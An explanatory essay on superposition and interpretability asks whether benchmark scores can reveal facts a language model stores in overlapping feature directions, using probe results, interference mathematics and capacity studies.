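# Whether capability benchmarks reveal knowledge stored in superposed model features

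## Benchmarks, features and superposition

A capability benchmark measures what a language model can do, using a fixed set of questions and a fixed scoring rule. The score depends only on the model's answers. The model computes those answers using long lists of numbers, and many researchers think that it represents more properties of its input in such a list than the list has entries. They call this superposition, in which the properties lie along overlapping directions but some procedure can still recover their values. A fact that a model holds in this form may or may not affect its answer, so it is unclear how much of this knowledge a benchmark can detect.

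In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" close to zero. "Volvo Buses" did not appear in any of 1,000 sampled answers. A benchmark would mark the model wrong on this question, just as it would a model whose training data had never mentioned the bus.

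The researchers then applied a linear probe to six candidate answers to this question. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, and they had trained it on other questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of the four wrong candidates, with "BMW" next to last. So something in Gemma's internal numbers separated the right maker from the wrong ones, although this didn't show in the model's ordinary answers.

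The bus example is weak evidence on its own. The probe gave its top candidate a score of only 0.465, less than even odds of being correct. The two correct candidates are also the only two that repeat a word from the question, so simply favoring repetition would have ranked the six equally well. The main evidence is the averages that Gekhman and colleagues report over about 1,700 questions. But the example does show that a wrong answer, which always scores zero, can have different causes. Training may never have stored the fact. The model may have stored it in a form that its later layers fail to read, for instance because other active properties obscure it. Or the fact may have been stored and readable, but the model wrote something else anyway.

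### From answers to a score

An evaluator puts each benchmark question into a prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a decoding rule turns those probabilities into one answer. The most common rule, greedy decoding, picks the most likely token at each step. A grader compares the answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong, and the score is the share of answers marked right.

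Each step of a benchmark loses information. Gekhman and colleagues built their questions from database entries about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, which they chose because the answers are hard to guess and each question has only one. Exact matching would still have marked "Volvo" wrong where the reference answer was "Volvo Buses", so they used a second language model as judge, which accepted both. With greedy decoding, Gemma answered 22.7% of the questions correctly, Llama 3 8B 22.1% and Mistral 7B 18.8%.

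Such a figure depends on how answers are chosen as well as on the model. Gekhman and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing among Gemma's 1,000 sampled answers, using the same weights and questions. Picking one at random gave 11.3%, and picking the most probable one gave 23.2%. Always picking a correct answer when there was one would have given 49.8%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses.

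The score for a single question is also coarse. A model that answers wrongly gets the same score whether it rated the correct answer just below the wrong one or gave it no chance at all. A correct response is ambiguous too, because a model may write "NYC" and still rate "New York City" below some wrong city.

### Weights, hidden states and feature directions

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one position in a text, and it exists only while the model processes that text. If Gemma has learned who makes the B58 bus, its weights store that fact even when no one asks about it. When a question mentions the bus, the model uses its weights to compute hidden states, and if the model recalls the fact, one of them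 encodes something like "made by Volvo Buses".

Gekhman and colleagues want to know what a model holds in its weights, but their probe takes hidden states as input. They keep the tested facts out of the probe's training data, so whatever the probe picks up should come from the model (or from the wording of the question, as in the bus case). If the probe finds nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because a prompt can fail to call up a stored fact.

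A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is about a bus maker". This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three versions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron of its own. The paper tentatively uses the third.

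A feature direction is the direction in the hidden state along which the model writes the feature's value. In symbols, with *d* features and a hidden state *h* of *m* numbers,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*_d *w*_d

where *f*ᵢ is the value of feature *i* and *w*ᵢ is its direction, itself a list of *m* numbers. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words: take the list for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if gender had a direction of its own. The features may depend on the text in very complicated ways. Only the last step, from feature values to hidden state, is a plain weighted sum.

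The claim that hidden states have this form is a conjecture called the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues gave reasons to expect it. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is linear, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction. There are apparent exceptions. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describes work in which the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles in a plane, and edits within that plane changed the model's answers.

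Even this exception is in dispute. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress records of which common words occur together in stretches of Wikipedia text. The network also represented the twelve months as a circle, although each month was a yes-or-no feature with one direction. The circle arose because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. Shi and colleagues conclude that researchers can discuss superposition using only the weak form of the hypothesis, which holds that the particular features under study are linear, without assuming that every concept is. Linear features need not be intelligible, either. According to a comment on the essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, the two properties are logically independent, and a network could work mostly with directions that people find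 very hard to understand.

### Superposition, and why polysemantic neurons are a different matter

Researchers had already proposed that networks hold more features than dimensions, and related ideas existed in neuroscience and the mathematics of compressed sensing. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated it in 2022 by training very small networks on artificial data. In one experiment, the network had to pass five features through a list of two numbers. When the features were often active, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions in a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

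Prieto and colleagues later gave superposition an exact definition, which Shi and colleagues adopted. A set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold.

1. **Overlap.** The direction of every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with the direction of at least one other. (To get the inner product, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. Zero means that the directions are at right angles.)
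2. **Recoverability.** A single decoder, given only the hidden state, returns the value of every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε. The measure is *R*² = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of the feature), which has to reach at least 1 − ε. An *R*² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average.

Superposition requires features that overlap but can still be recovered. Two independent yes-or-no features written along the same direction overlap completely, but when exactly one is active, no decoder can determine which. Features at right angles can be recovered perfectly but do not overlap, and a list of *m* numbers has room for only *m* of them. Beyond *m* features, some overlap is unavoidable. Overlap usually causes interference, the error that other active features add when a readout recovers one of them, although Prieto and colleagues found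 that it can also help where features tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do.

People often confuse superposition with polysemanticity. A neuron is a single entry in one of the network's lists of numbers, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties. Superposition was one proposed explanation of such neurons, but they can arise without it. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two features in a list of two numbers have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron tracks one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Either feature now moves both neurons, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the directions are still at right angles. Rotating back restores the original numbers exactly, and by the first condition nothing is in superposition. Polysemanticity depends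 on how the features line up with the neurons, while superposition depends on the angles between the features. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this case alongside features that the network represents nonlinearly and representations that combine parts without having features at all.

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published an essay arguing that the field had misread its classic evidence for polysemantic neurons. One neuron in an early image model is famous for responding to both cat faces and car fronts, but he said it responds to a pointed, V-shaped outline that the two share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he estimated from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron "poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative responses, taken separately) have one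 main function. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, had one main meaning.

If the estimates hold up, they remove one of the original reasons for believing in superposition, but the directions the neurons write to would still overlap. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which write their results into a hidden state of only 1,600 dimensions. Even if every neuron is clean, 6,400 directions cannot all be at right angles in that space. The second condition is that the neurons' values remain recoverable from the hidden state, which an audit of neurons does not test.

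### Six claims about a feature

"The model has the feature" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence. Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims, which the table restates in plain words and applies to the bus.

| Claim | What has to hold | In the case of the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Represented | Some decoder predicts the feature better with the hidden state than without it | A guess at the maker improves once the guesser has Gemma's hidden states |
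| Accessible | A stated kind of readout recovers the value within a stated error | A linear readout recovers "made by Volvo Buses" to the chosen tolerance |
| Identified | Researchers recover the direction itself, up to order, sign and scale | They can point to the direction for "made by Volvo Buses" |
| Substitutable | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the hidden state | Gemma's answers about buses survive the swap |
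| Causally used | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Erasing the direction changes which maker Gemma names |
| Mechanistically explained | The account predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to | It forecasts correctly what a new edit will do |

Shi and colleagues describe the levels in the table as commitments to evidence and deny that they form a universal chain of implications, so meeting a higher level does not always mean meeting the lower ones. A decoder can return good values while the directions behind them remain unknown. A reconstruction can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing the original computation. A later layer may use a feature without recovering its value to the stated tolerance, which gives causal use without accessibility.

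The probe in the Volvo case provides relatively weak evidence of stored knowledge. It ranked six answers correctly. Together with the averages over many questions, this suggests that Gemma's hidden states represent whether an answer is right. But ranking answers is a weaker test than recovering a value within a set error. The probe also provides no evidence that Gemma used the information, since Gemma's own answer disagreed with the probe's ranking.

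A correct benchmark answer is evidence about a model's behaviour, so it bears only indirectly on the six claims, which concern the model's internals. A model computes its next token from its last hidden state. If it answers hard-to-guess questions well above chance, that state must carry information about the answers, and the model's output layer must be able to read it. The result therefore supports the first claim, and a rough form of the second, for that answer under that prompt. It does not identify a direction or show whether the direction overlaps with others.

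An argument from Elhage and colleagues shows why no number of further questions would fill the gap. Take a model's word embeddings, apply any invertible linear transformation to them, and build the reverse transformation into the weights that come next. The new model gives the same output as the old one on every input. Suppose now that two features had the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the transformation turns these into (1, 0) and (1, 1). The inner product goes from 0 to 1 and both values are still recoverable, so by the two-condition definition the pair was not in superposition before and is in superposition now. No answer has changed. (The trick has a limit: it cannot put three directions at right angles in a plane, so where features outnumber dimensions some overlap survives any such transformation.)

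In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. An open-ended evolutionary search had produced a network that draws a skull. The researchers trained a second network by conventional gradient descent to draw exactly the same skull, then displayed every hidden neuron of both as an image. The evolved network was built largely from coherent, reusable parts, while the trained one had split single concepts into disconnected pieces that interfered with one another. A benchmark would give both networks the same score even if it tested every pixel, which would cover all possible inputs. These networks are tiny, and the disorder in the trained one is not the same thing as superposition. The paper is a position paper and offers the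 comparison with large language models as an analogy.

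## How overlapping features are read back, and when overlap hides one

A stored feature can help a model answer a question only if later layers manage to read it, and overlap adds noise to the reading. Shi and colleagues write the noise out for a linear readout, which recovers feature *i* by taking the inner product of the hidden state *h* with a readout direction *v*ᵢ. The hidden state here is the weighted sum of feature directions plus a residual *r*, meaning anything in it that the listed features do not describe. Multiplying out gives

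*v*ᵢ·*h* = (*v*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ + Σⱼ (*v*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ + *v*ᵢ·*r*

where the sum runs over every feature *j* other than *i*. The three terms are the signal, the interference and the residual's contribution. In the simplest readout, *v*ᵢ is the feature's own direction, scaled to length 1. The signal is then exactly *f*ᵢ, and every other feature adds its value times its overlap with feature *i*.

An inactive feature, meaning one whose value is zero, adds nothing to the hidden state. Even if the weights store the feature perfectly, no readout of that state can reveal whether the model has it. Inactive features also cause no interference, so whether overlap hides a feature depends on which other features the same text activates.

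### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example stores two yes-or-no features, A and B, in a single number *h*. A has the direction 1 and B the direction −1, so *h* is A's value minus B's. Each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. The next layer can read them back with a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer takes ReLU(*h*) as the value of A and ReLU(−*h*) as the value of B.

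When only A is active, *h* is 1 and both readings are correct. They are also correct when only B is active (*h* is −1) and when neither is (*h* is 0). When both are active they cancel, *h* is again 0, and the readout returns zero for both. This happens with probability *p*². The variance of a yes-or-no feature is *p*(1 − *p*), so the share of it that the readout explains is

*R*² = 1 − *p*² / [*p*(1 − *p*)] = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

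That comes to 89% if each feature is active a tenth of the time, and 99% if each is active a hundredth of the time.

Without the ReLU, the best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance, however rare the features are. Its estimate of A is *p* + *h*/2, which is wrong by about a half whenever only one of the two features is active. Rarer features produce fewer of these errors but also have less variance to explain, so the ratio of error to variance stays the same. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score for a linear probe doesn't necessarily mean the feature is absent. Their conclusion applies to probes that estimate the feature's value. A linear classifier only decides whether A is active, so with a threshold at *h* = 0.5 it would be wrong only when both features are active.

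The network's error is often lower when A and B share the dimension. If it gave the whole dimension to A and dropped B, its expected squared error would be *p*, since it would miss B every time. With sharing, the expected error is 2*p*², which is smaller whenever *p* is below one half. Elhage and colleagues studied networks with 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions. As they made the features rarer, the less important ones shared first, in opposite pairs like A and B, and the most important ones each kept their own dimension for longer. If language models do the same, interference mainly affects features that seldom help predict text, probably including the maker of an obscure bus.

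### Three features in two dimensions

Three features in a plane illustrate more ways the readout can fail. Their directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart, so every pair has an inner product of −0.5. The readout takes the inner product of the hidden state with each direction and applies a ReLU. If every active feature has the value 1, the results are as follows.

| Active features | Inner products for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
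|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 (exact) |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 (right features, half strength) |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 (nothing) |

All the interference in the top row is negative, so the ReLU removes it without shrinking the true signals. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks tend to use such arrangements for this reason. The networks can also handle small positive interference by subtracting a constant before the ReLU, but this shrinks the true signals too.

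This system's score on a benchmark would depend on how many features each question activates. If the answer requires reading one feature, the system would get every question right when only that feature is active and every question wrong when all three are. With two active, the result would depend on the next layer's threshold. A layer with a threshold of 0.25 would always be right, while one with a threshold of 0.75 would always miss the feature. The weights are the same in every case, so a perfect score on the one-feature questions would not reveal the failure on the others.

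The hidden state keeps enough information to correct the failure with two active features, but not the failure with three. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three directions for red, green and blue. If no colour mixes more than two of them, each point in the plane stands for only one colour, so a better decoder could undo the halving. Once all three may be present, different colours can land on the same point. For example, a dark red with one third of full red and no green or blue lands on the same point as a medium salmon with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. Neither the next layer nor an outside probe can separate the two, because the hidden state no longer contains the difference.

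When two features have unequal values, the simple readout can also lose one that the hidden state still encodes. If A is 1 and B is 0.4, the inner product for B is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The ReLU turns this into zero, so the next layer gets no sign of B. A decoder outside the model could still work out both values exactly from the hidden state, provided it can assume that at most two features are active.

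### Thousands of features in thousands of dimensions

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which leaves far more room to spread directions out. There is still a minimum amount of overlap. For *d* directions of length 1 in *m* dimensions, with *d* greater than *m*, square the inner product of every feature with every other and add them all up, counting each pair in both orders. The total is at least

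*d*(*d* − *m*)/*m*

The bound follows from arranging all the inner products in a *d*-by-*d* table. The table's diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *d*. Because the directions lie in *m* dimensions, at most *m* of those eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of their squares is therefore at least *d*²/*m*, the value it takes when all *m* are equal. This sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries, so subtracting the *d* ones on the diagonal gives the bound, *d*²/*m* − *d*. Both small examples meet it exactly, with totals of 2 and 1.5.

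If a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores 16,384 features, spread as well as the bound allows, the average squared overlap is about 0.00018, so a typical overlap is 0.0135. When other features are active with size 1 and their contributions have random signs, the squares of those contributions add up, so the typical interference is 0.0135 times the square root of the number of other active features. The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of stored features, keeping the 4,096 dimensions fixed.

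| Features stored | 50 active | 200 active | 1,000 active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 16,384 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The noise depends far more on how many features are active together than on how many the layer stores. Increasing the number of stored features from 16,384 to a million raises the noise by about 15%, and storing still more would hardly change it. The noise becomes about four and a half times as large when the number of active features rises from 50 to 1,000.

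Suppose the next layer treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, and the interference roughly follows a bell curve. With 50 features active in the layer with 16,384 features, the next layer would misclassify fewer than one feature in ten million. With 1,000 active, it would misclassify about one in eight, missing about 120 features that are present and detecting about 1,900 that are not.

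The calculation assumes ideal spacing and random signs, and a real model may have neither. If the contributions of 50 active features all had the same sign, the interference would be 0.68 instead of 0.10, enough to push an absent feature over the threshold. Features that tend to occur together could produce this kind of interference. They could also strengthen one another's readings, as Prieto and colleagues found in their networks.

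Different measures of recovery can also give conflicting results for the same layer. With 50 features active, a feature of size 1 reads as 1 give or take 0.1, which looks accurate, but by *R*² this readout does worse than guessing zero every time. Each feature is active in only 0.3% of texts, so its variance is about 0.003, while the interference is present in every text and has a variance of about 0.009. A different linear readout would not help much, because Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features of equal variance, no linear readout can explain more than *m*/*d* of the variance on average, which is a quarter here. Applying a threshold removes most of the error, since nearly all of it consists of small readings for absent features.

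### How wide a layer has to be

These calculations take the layer as given. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) instead asked how many dimensions a layer needs for some readout to recover all *d* of its features. They assumed that at most *k* features are active at once, with values between −1 and 1, and required the error on each feature to stay below a fixed tolerance ε for every allowed combination. The number of dimensions needed depends on the kind of readout.

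With one fixed linear map, a width of order *k*² log *d* is enough to read the features back, and every design needs at least order (*k*²/log *k*) log(*d*/*k*). The upper bound comes from keeping every overlap below ε/*k*, so that *k* active features together add at most ε of interference. Overlaps between random directions shrink like one over the square root of the width, so making them *k* times smaller takes *k*² times as many dimensions. The factor log *d* keeps the overlap below ε/*k* for every pair of features at once.

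The lower bound is harder to prove, because the readout may use directions other than the feature directions. The readout direction for one feature only needs to have little overlap with the directions of the others. It can even be almost at right angles to the direction of the feature it reads, so a probe that works well may not show the direction in which the model stores that feature. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed is still near-quadratic. With too few dimensions, some readout direction overlaps noticeably with at least 2*k* other features. At least *k* of those overlaps have the same sign, and a text that activates those *k* features produces too large an error.

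A readout that exploits sparsity needs much less width than a linear map. Basis pursuit, for example, finds the combination of feature values with the smallest total absolute value that would produce the observed hidden state. As Garg and colleagues recount, Candès, Tao and others proved in 2006 that, with suitable feature directions, this method recovers every value exactly at a width of order *k* log(*d*/*k*). Ignoring logarithmic factors, doubling the number of active features doubles the width this method needs but quadruples the width a linear map needs.

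A single layer of a language model is more like the linear map than like basis pursuit. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the hidden state, adds a constant and applies a simple function such as a ReLU. Garg and colleagues show that the constant and the function do not remove the near-quadratic requirement, even when the neuron only has to detect whether a yes-or-no feature is active. So a hidden state can determine every active feature, and a tool that uses more computation could recover them, even though the next layer cannot read them all reliably. It is not known how much more several layers in a row could recover, and Garg and colleagues leave even two-layer decoders to later work.

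Specifying which 50 of 16,384 features are active takes fewer than 500 bits, and a list of 4,096 numbers can hold many times that. The difficulty is reading the features back with little computation.

The widths above guarantee recovery for every possible combination, and ordinary text does not present every combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat the average and the worst case separately, for yes-or-no features and a readout with a ReLU. If the active features are a random selection, the readout identifies exactly the right set with high probability as long as their number stays below order *m*/log *d*. To succeed on every set, their number has to stay below order √*m*. The team's exact formula for perfectly even overlaps gives 37 active features for a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 features, if directions that even exist at that size. (These are growth rates. The constants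 in the theorem on random selections are cautious, and at this size it guarantees only about 31 features with 90% probability.)

A benchmark of a few hundred typical questions is closer to a random draw of feature combinations than to a search for the worst one, so a model could pass every question and still have sets of features that its layers cannot read together. Real text doesn't activate features at random, though, so neither theorem predicts a benchmark score.

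### Why storing is cheaper than computing

To answer the question about the Volvo B58, a model has to preserve features like "mentions B58" and "mentions Volvo" and also combine them into a new feature, "made by Volvo Buses". Shi and colleagues report two lines of work on what such combinations require.

Adler and Shavit compared storing and computing in 2024, using features of the form "X and Y are both active". A layer needs a width of order log *q* to store *q* such features when only a few are active at a time, but it needs far more to compute them. Their lower bound covers a network of fixed depth whose weights can be set to produce any chosen ordering of the *q* features. Specifying an ordering takes about *q* log *q* bits, and a layer of width *m* has only *m*² weights to hold them, so *m* must be at least of order √(*q* log *q*). Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes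 close to this limit. A layer of width *m* can therefore store a number of features that grows exponentially with *m*, but it can compute only about *m*²/log *m*. The limit applies to networks that can be set up for any task in the family, and one particular task may need less width.

Hänni and colleagues, also in 2024, showed how neurons can share this work. Each neuron in their design connects to a random subset of the input features and responds when at least two of them are active. The readout tests whether X and Y are both active by averaging the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both. Other active features also set off some of these neurons, but the errors largely average out if few features are active. With each input feature on its own neuron, the required width grows only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that power is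 about 25 billion (using base 2), so the result proves that such a layer exists but doesn't give a practical size.

In the same work, Hänni and colleagues found that suitable networks with random weights already make every pairwise combination of features readable, to within a small error. A readout from outside the network could therefore find "mentions B58 and mentions Volvo" even if the network had never learned to do anything with that combination.

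Whether training finds such shared computation is a separate question, and Shi and colleagues describe a dispute that shows how a score can mislead about it. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and they took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the set-up had mixed the features slightly into one another's targets. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

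Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and dropped the others. When they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes much more heavily, the network learned to share neurons between features. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. In every pair of features they tested, moving one feature's pattern of activity onto the other's neurons changed the output to match. So small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but the better score in the original experiment had a different cause.

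### Evidence from trained language models

A language model's output layer assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary usually has many more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so some of these directions must overlap. But superposition also requires that feature values be recoverable.

A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, connects overlap to how well models predict text. Among many evenly spread directions in *m* dimensions, the average squared overlap is about 1/*m*. Liu and colleagues argued that prediction error in a toy model with strong superposition should also fall in proportion to 1/*m*, so that doubling the width halves the error. They then fitted open-weight language models of different widths and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, fairly close to the predicted 1. But they counted tokens as the features and examined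 only the output layer, so they did not test the middle layers, where a model would recall a fact. The agreement between the exponents also does not establish that interference causes the error.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assumed that hidden states are sums of a few directions from a large fixed set. They then derived what sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from hidden states, should find. If the assumption holds, a small dictionary should pick up the most common true features, and larger dictionaries should keep those and add rarer ones. Earlier studies had suggested that dictionaries are unstable, with broad features splitting into narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

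Peng and colleagues tested this on two large embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, the largest of which had 131,072 entries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds directions at right angles to each other, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.

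Superposition would produce stable dictionaries larger than the hidden state, so this is indirect evidence for it. But about 30% of the latents in the smaller dictionaries lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, embedding models do not answer questions, and agreement between dictionaries does not show that a model uses the directions in them. In *Signal in the Noise*, however, Gong, Lai and colleagues found pairs of latents with unrelated meanings that interfere strongly in language models. They report that these associations carry over between models and influence what the models write.

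The evidence makes overlap in language models close to certain and superposition likely. It doesn't settle how many features are active at once when a model reads an ordinary question, and the amount of interference depends mostly on that number. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, interference would cause few errors with 50 active features but constant errors with 1,000.

### Whether interference causes wrong answers

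The most direct evidence comes from inputs designed to cause mistakes. An attacker can change an input slightly so that many small overlaps all push one reading in the same direction, as in the case where 50 features produced interference of 0.68. Elhage and colleagues observed that as superposition formed in a toy network, the network became more than three times as vulnerable to such changes.

Shi and colleagues describe a more detailed 2026 test by Stevinson and colleagues, who used the directions in a small classifier to calculate which change would do the most damage. Attacks found by an ordinary search pointed in almost exactly the calculated direction. When Stevinson's team gave the classifier as many dimensions as classes, its directions moved to right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In larger image classifiers, the team found only a correlation between interference in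 the final layer and the pattern of successful attacks, though the correlation grew stronger as they narrowed the layer.

So interference can cause wrong answers in small networks under attack. Unlike these attacks, most benchmark questions are not designed to push many overlaps in one direction. None of the work described above measures interference in a language model and checks whether it predicts which benchmark questions the model gets wrong.

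To test whether overlap hides a correct answer, a study would need to estimate the direction that encodes the answer and measure how much the other active features add along it, both for questions the model misses and for similar ones it gets right. It would then have to remove the interfering features and see whether the correct answer appears. Without that last step, a correlation between interference and wrong answers could simply mean that obscure facts have both weak signals and low scores.

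The answers alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The question about the Volvo bus might activate features of the BMW engine that hide those of the bus. But Gemma would give the same wrong answer if the link from "B58" to BMW were simply stronger because its training text had mentioned the engine much more often.

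## Which stored facts a fixed set of questions can reach

Overlap between features can hide a fact only after a question has activated it, and a benchmark's questions activate few of the facts a model stores. A benchmark that never mentions the Volvo B58 bus would not reveal that Gemma knows its maker, even if Gemma stored that fact in a direction free of interference.

### The chance that a question touches a given fact

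Suppose there were a list of every question that anyone could put to a model, and a benchmark were a random sample from it. If a share *p* of the questions on the list depend on a certain fact, each random question misses that fact with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that at least one of *n* questions touches it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table gives this chance for a test of 300 questions and for one of 14,042, the number in MMLU's test set. MMLU is a widely used benchmark of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects.

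| Share of possible questions that touch the fact | 300 questions | 14,042 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 75% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 13% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1.4% | 3,000,000 |

The maker of one model of bus probably belongs in the last row or below it.

A random sample is much better at measuring how much a model knows. With 14,042 random questions, an evaluator could estimate the share of the whole list that the model answers correctly to within about 0.8 percentage points, at 95% confidence. That margin stays the same however long the list is, just as a poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one. An evaluator could therefore learn from a random benchmark that a model answers about 60% of all questions correctly without knowing which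 ones.

A score of zero on randomly sampled questions also sets an upper limit on the share of a domain's questions that a model can answer. If that share is *q*, the model gets 300 random questions all wrong with probability (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. At *q* = 1% this is 4.9%, so 300 wrong answers put the share below about 1% at 95% confidence. In a domain of a million facts, the model could still answer questions about almost 10,000. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 questions, all answered wrongly.

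The limit applies only to the domain that the questions came from, so 300 failures on questions about bus makers are not evidence about record labels. It also requires open questions, because guessing alone would get about 75 of 300 four-option questions right. Finally, it covers only what the model can recall under that prompt, which may be less than it stores. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes many errors of leading models to a failure to recall facts they encode.

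### Why real benchmarks are not random samples

There is no list of all possible questions, so test writers can't sample from one at random. They start from subjects they know and prefer questions with one short answer that a grader can check. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls the result availability bias, a term from psychology for judging by the examples that come most easily to mind. A question set can only reveal knowledge on topics its writers thought of.

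Drawing questions from a database makes the sample more regular, but whoever built the database then decides which facts can be sampled. For example, the averages Gekhman and colleagues report describe only the four kinds of fact they drew from their database. Researchers can also use sparse autoencoders as a substitute for the missing list of stored facts, by checking which latents a benchmark activates.

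People write questions about things that matter to them, and those things also come up often in training text. If models remember frequent facts better, this bias probably makes benchmark scores overstate how much a model knows about obscure ones. The margin of error doesn't account for this bias, and adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the margin without reducing the bias.

### Bits in the answers and bits in the weights

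Two groups have measured how much information a network can store for each of its parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Both used invented data, so they knew exactly how much information it contained.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a name and randomly chosen attributes, including a birth date, a university and one of 263 employers. Specifying the employer takes about 8 bits, and specifying all the attributes takes 47.6 bits. A model that gives the correct employer a probability of 1 has stored all 8 bits. One that gives it a probability of one half has stored 1 bit less, and one that rates all the employers as equally likely has stored none. The researchers applied this count only to the words that state a fact, and proved that the weights must hold at least the resulting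 total.

They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on facts about up to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

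In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on meaningless sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every token therefore carried 11 bits and every sequence 704. The data contained no pattern to learn, so a model could predict a sequence better than chance only if it had memorised it. The team added up this advantage over all the sequences, then enlarged the dataset until the total stopped rising. For models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the total levelled off at roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

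*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes these results as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the figure depends on the set-up. In a similar experiment with random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8.

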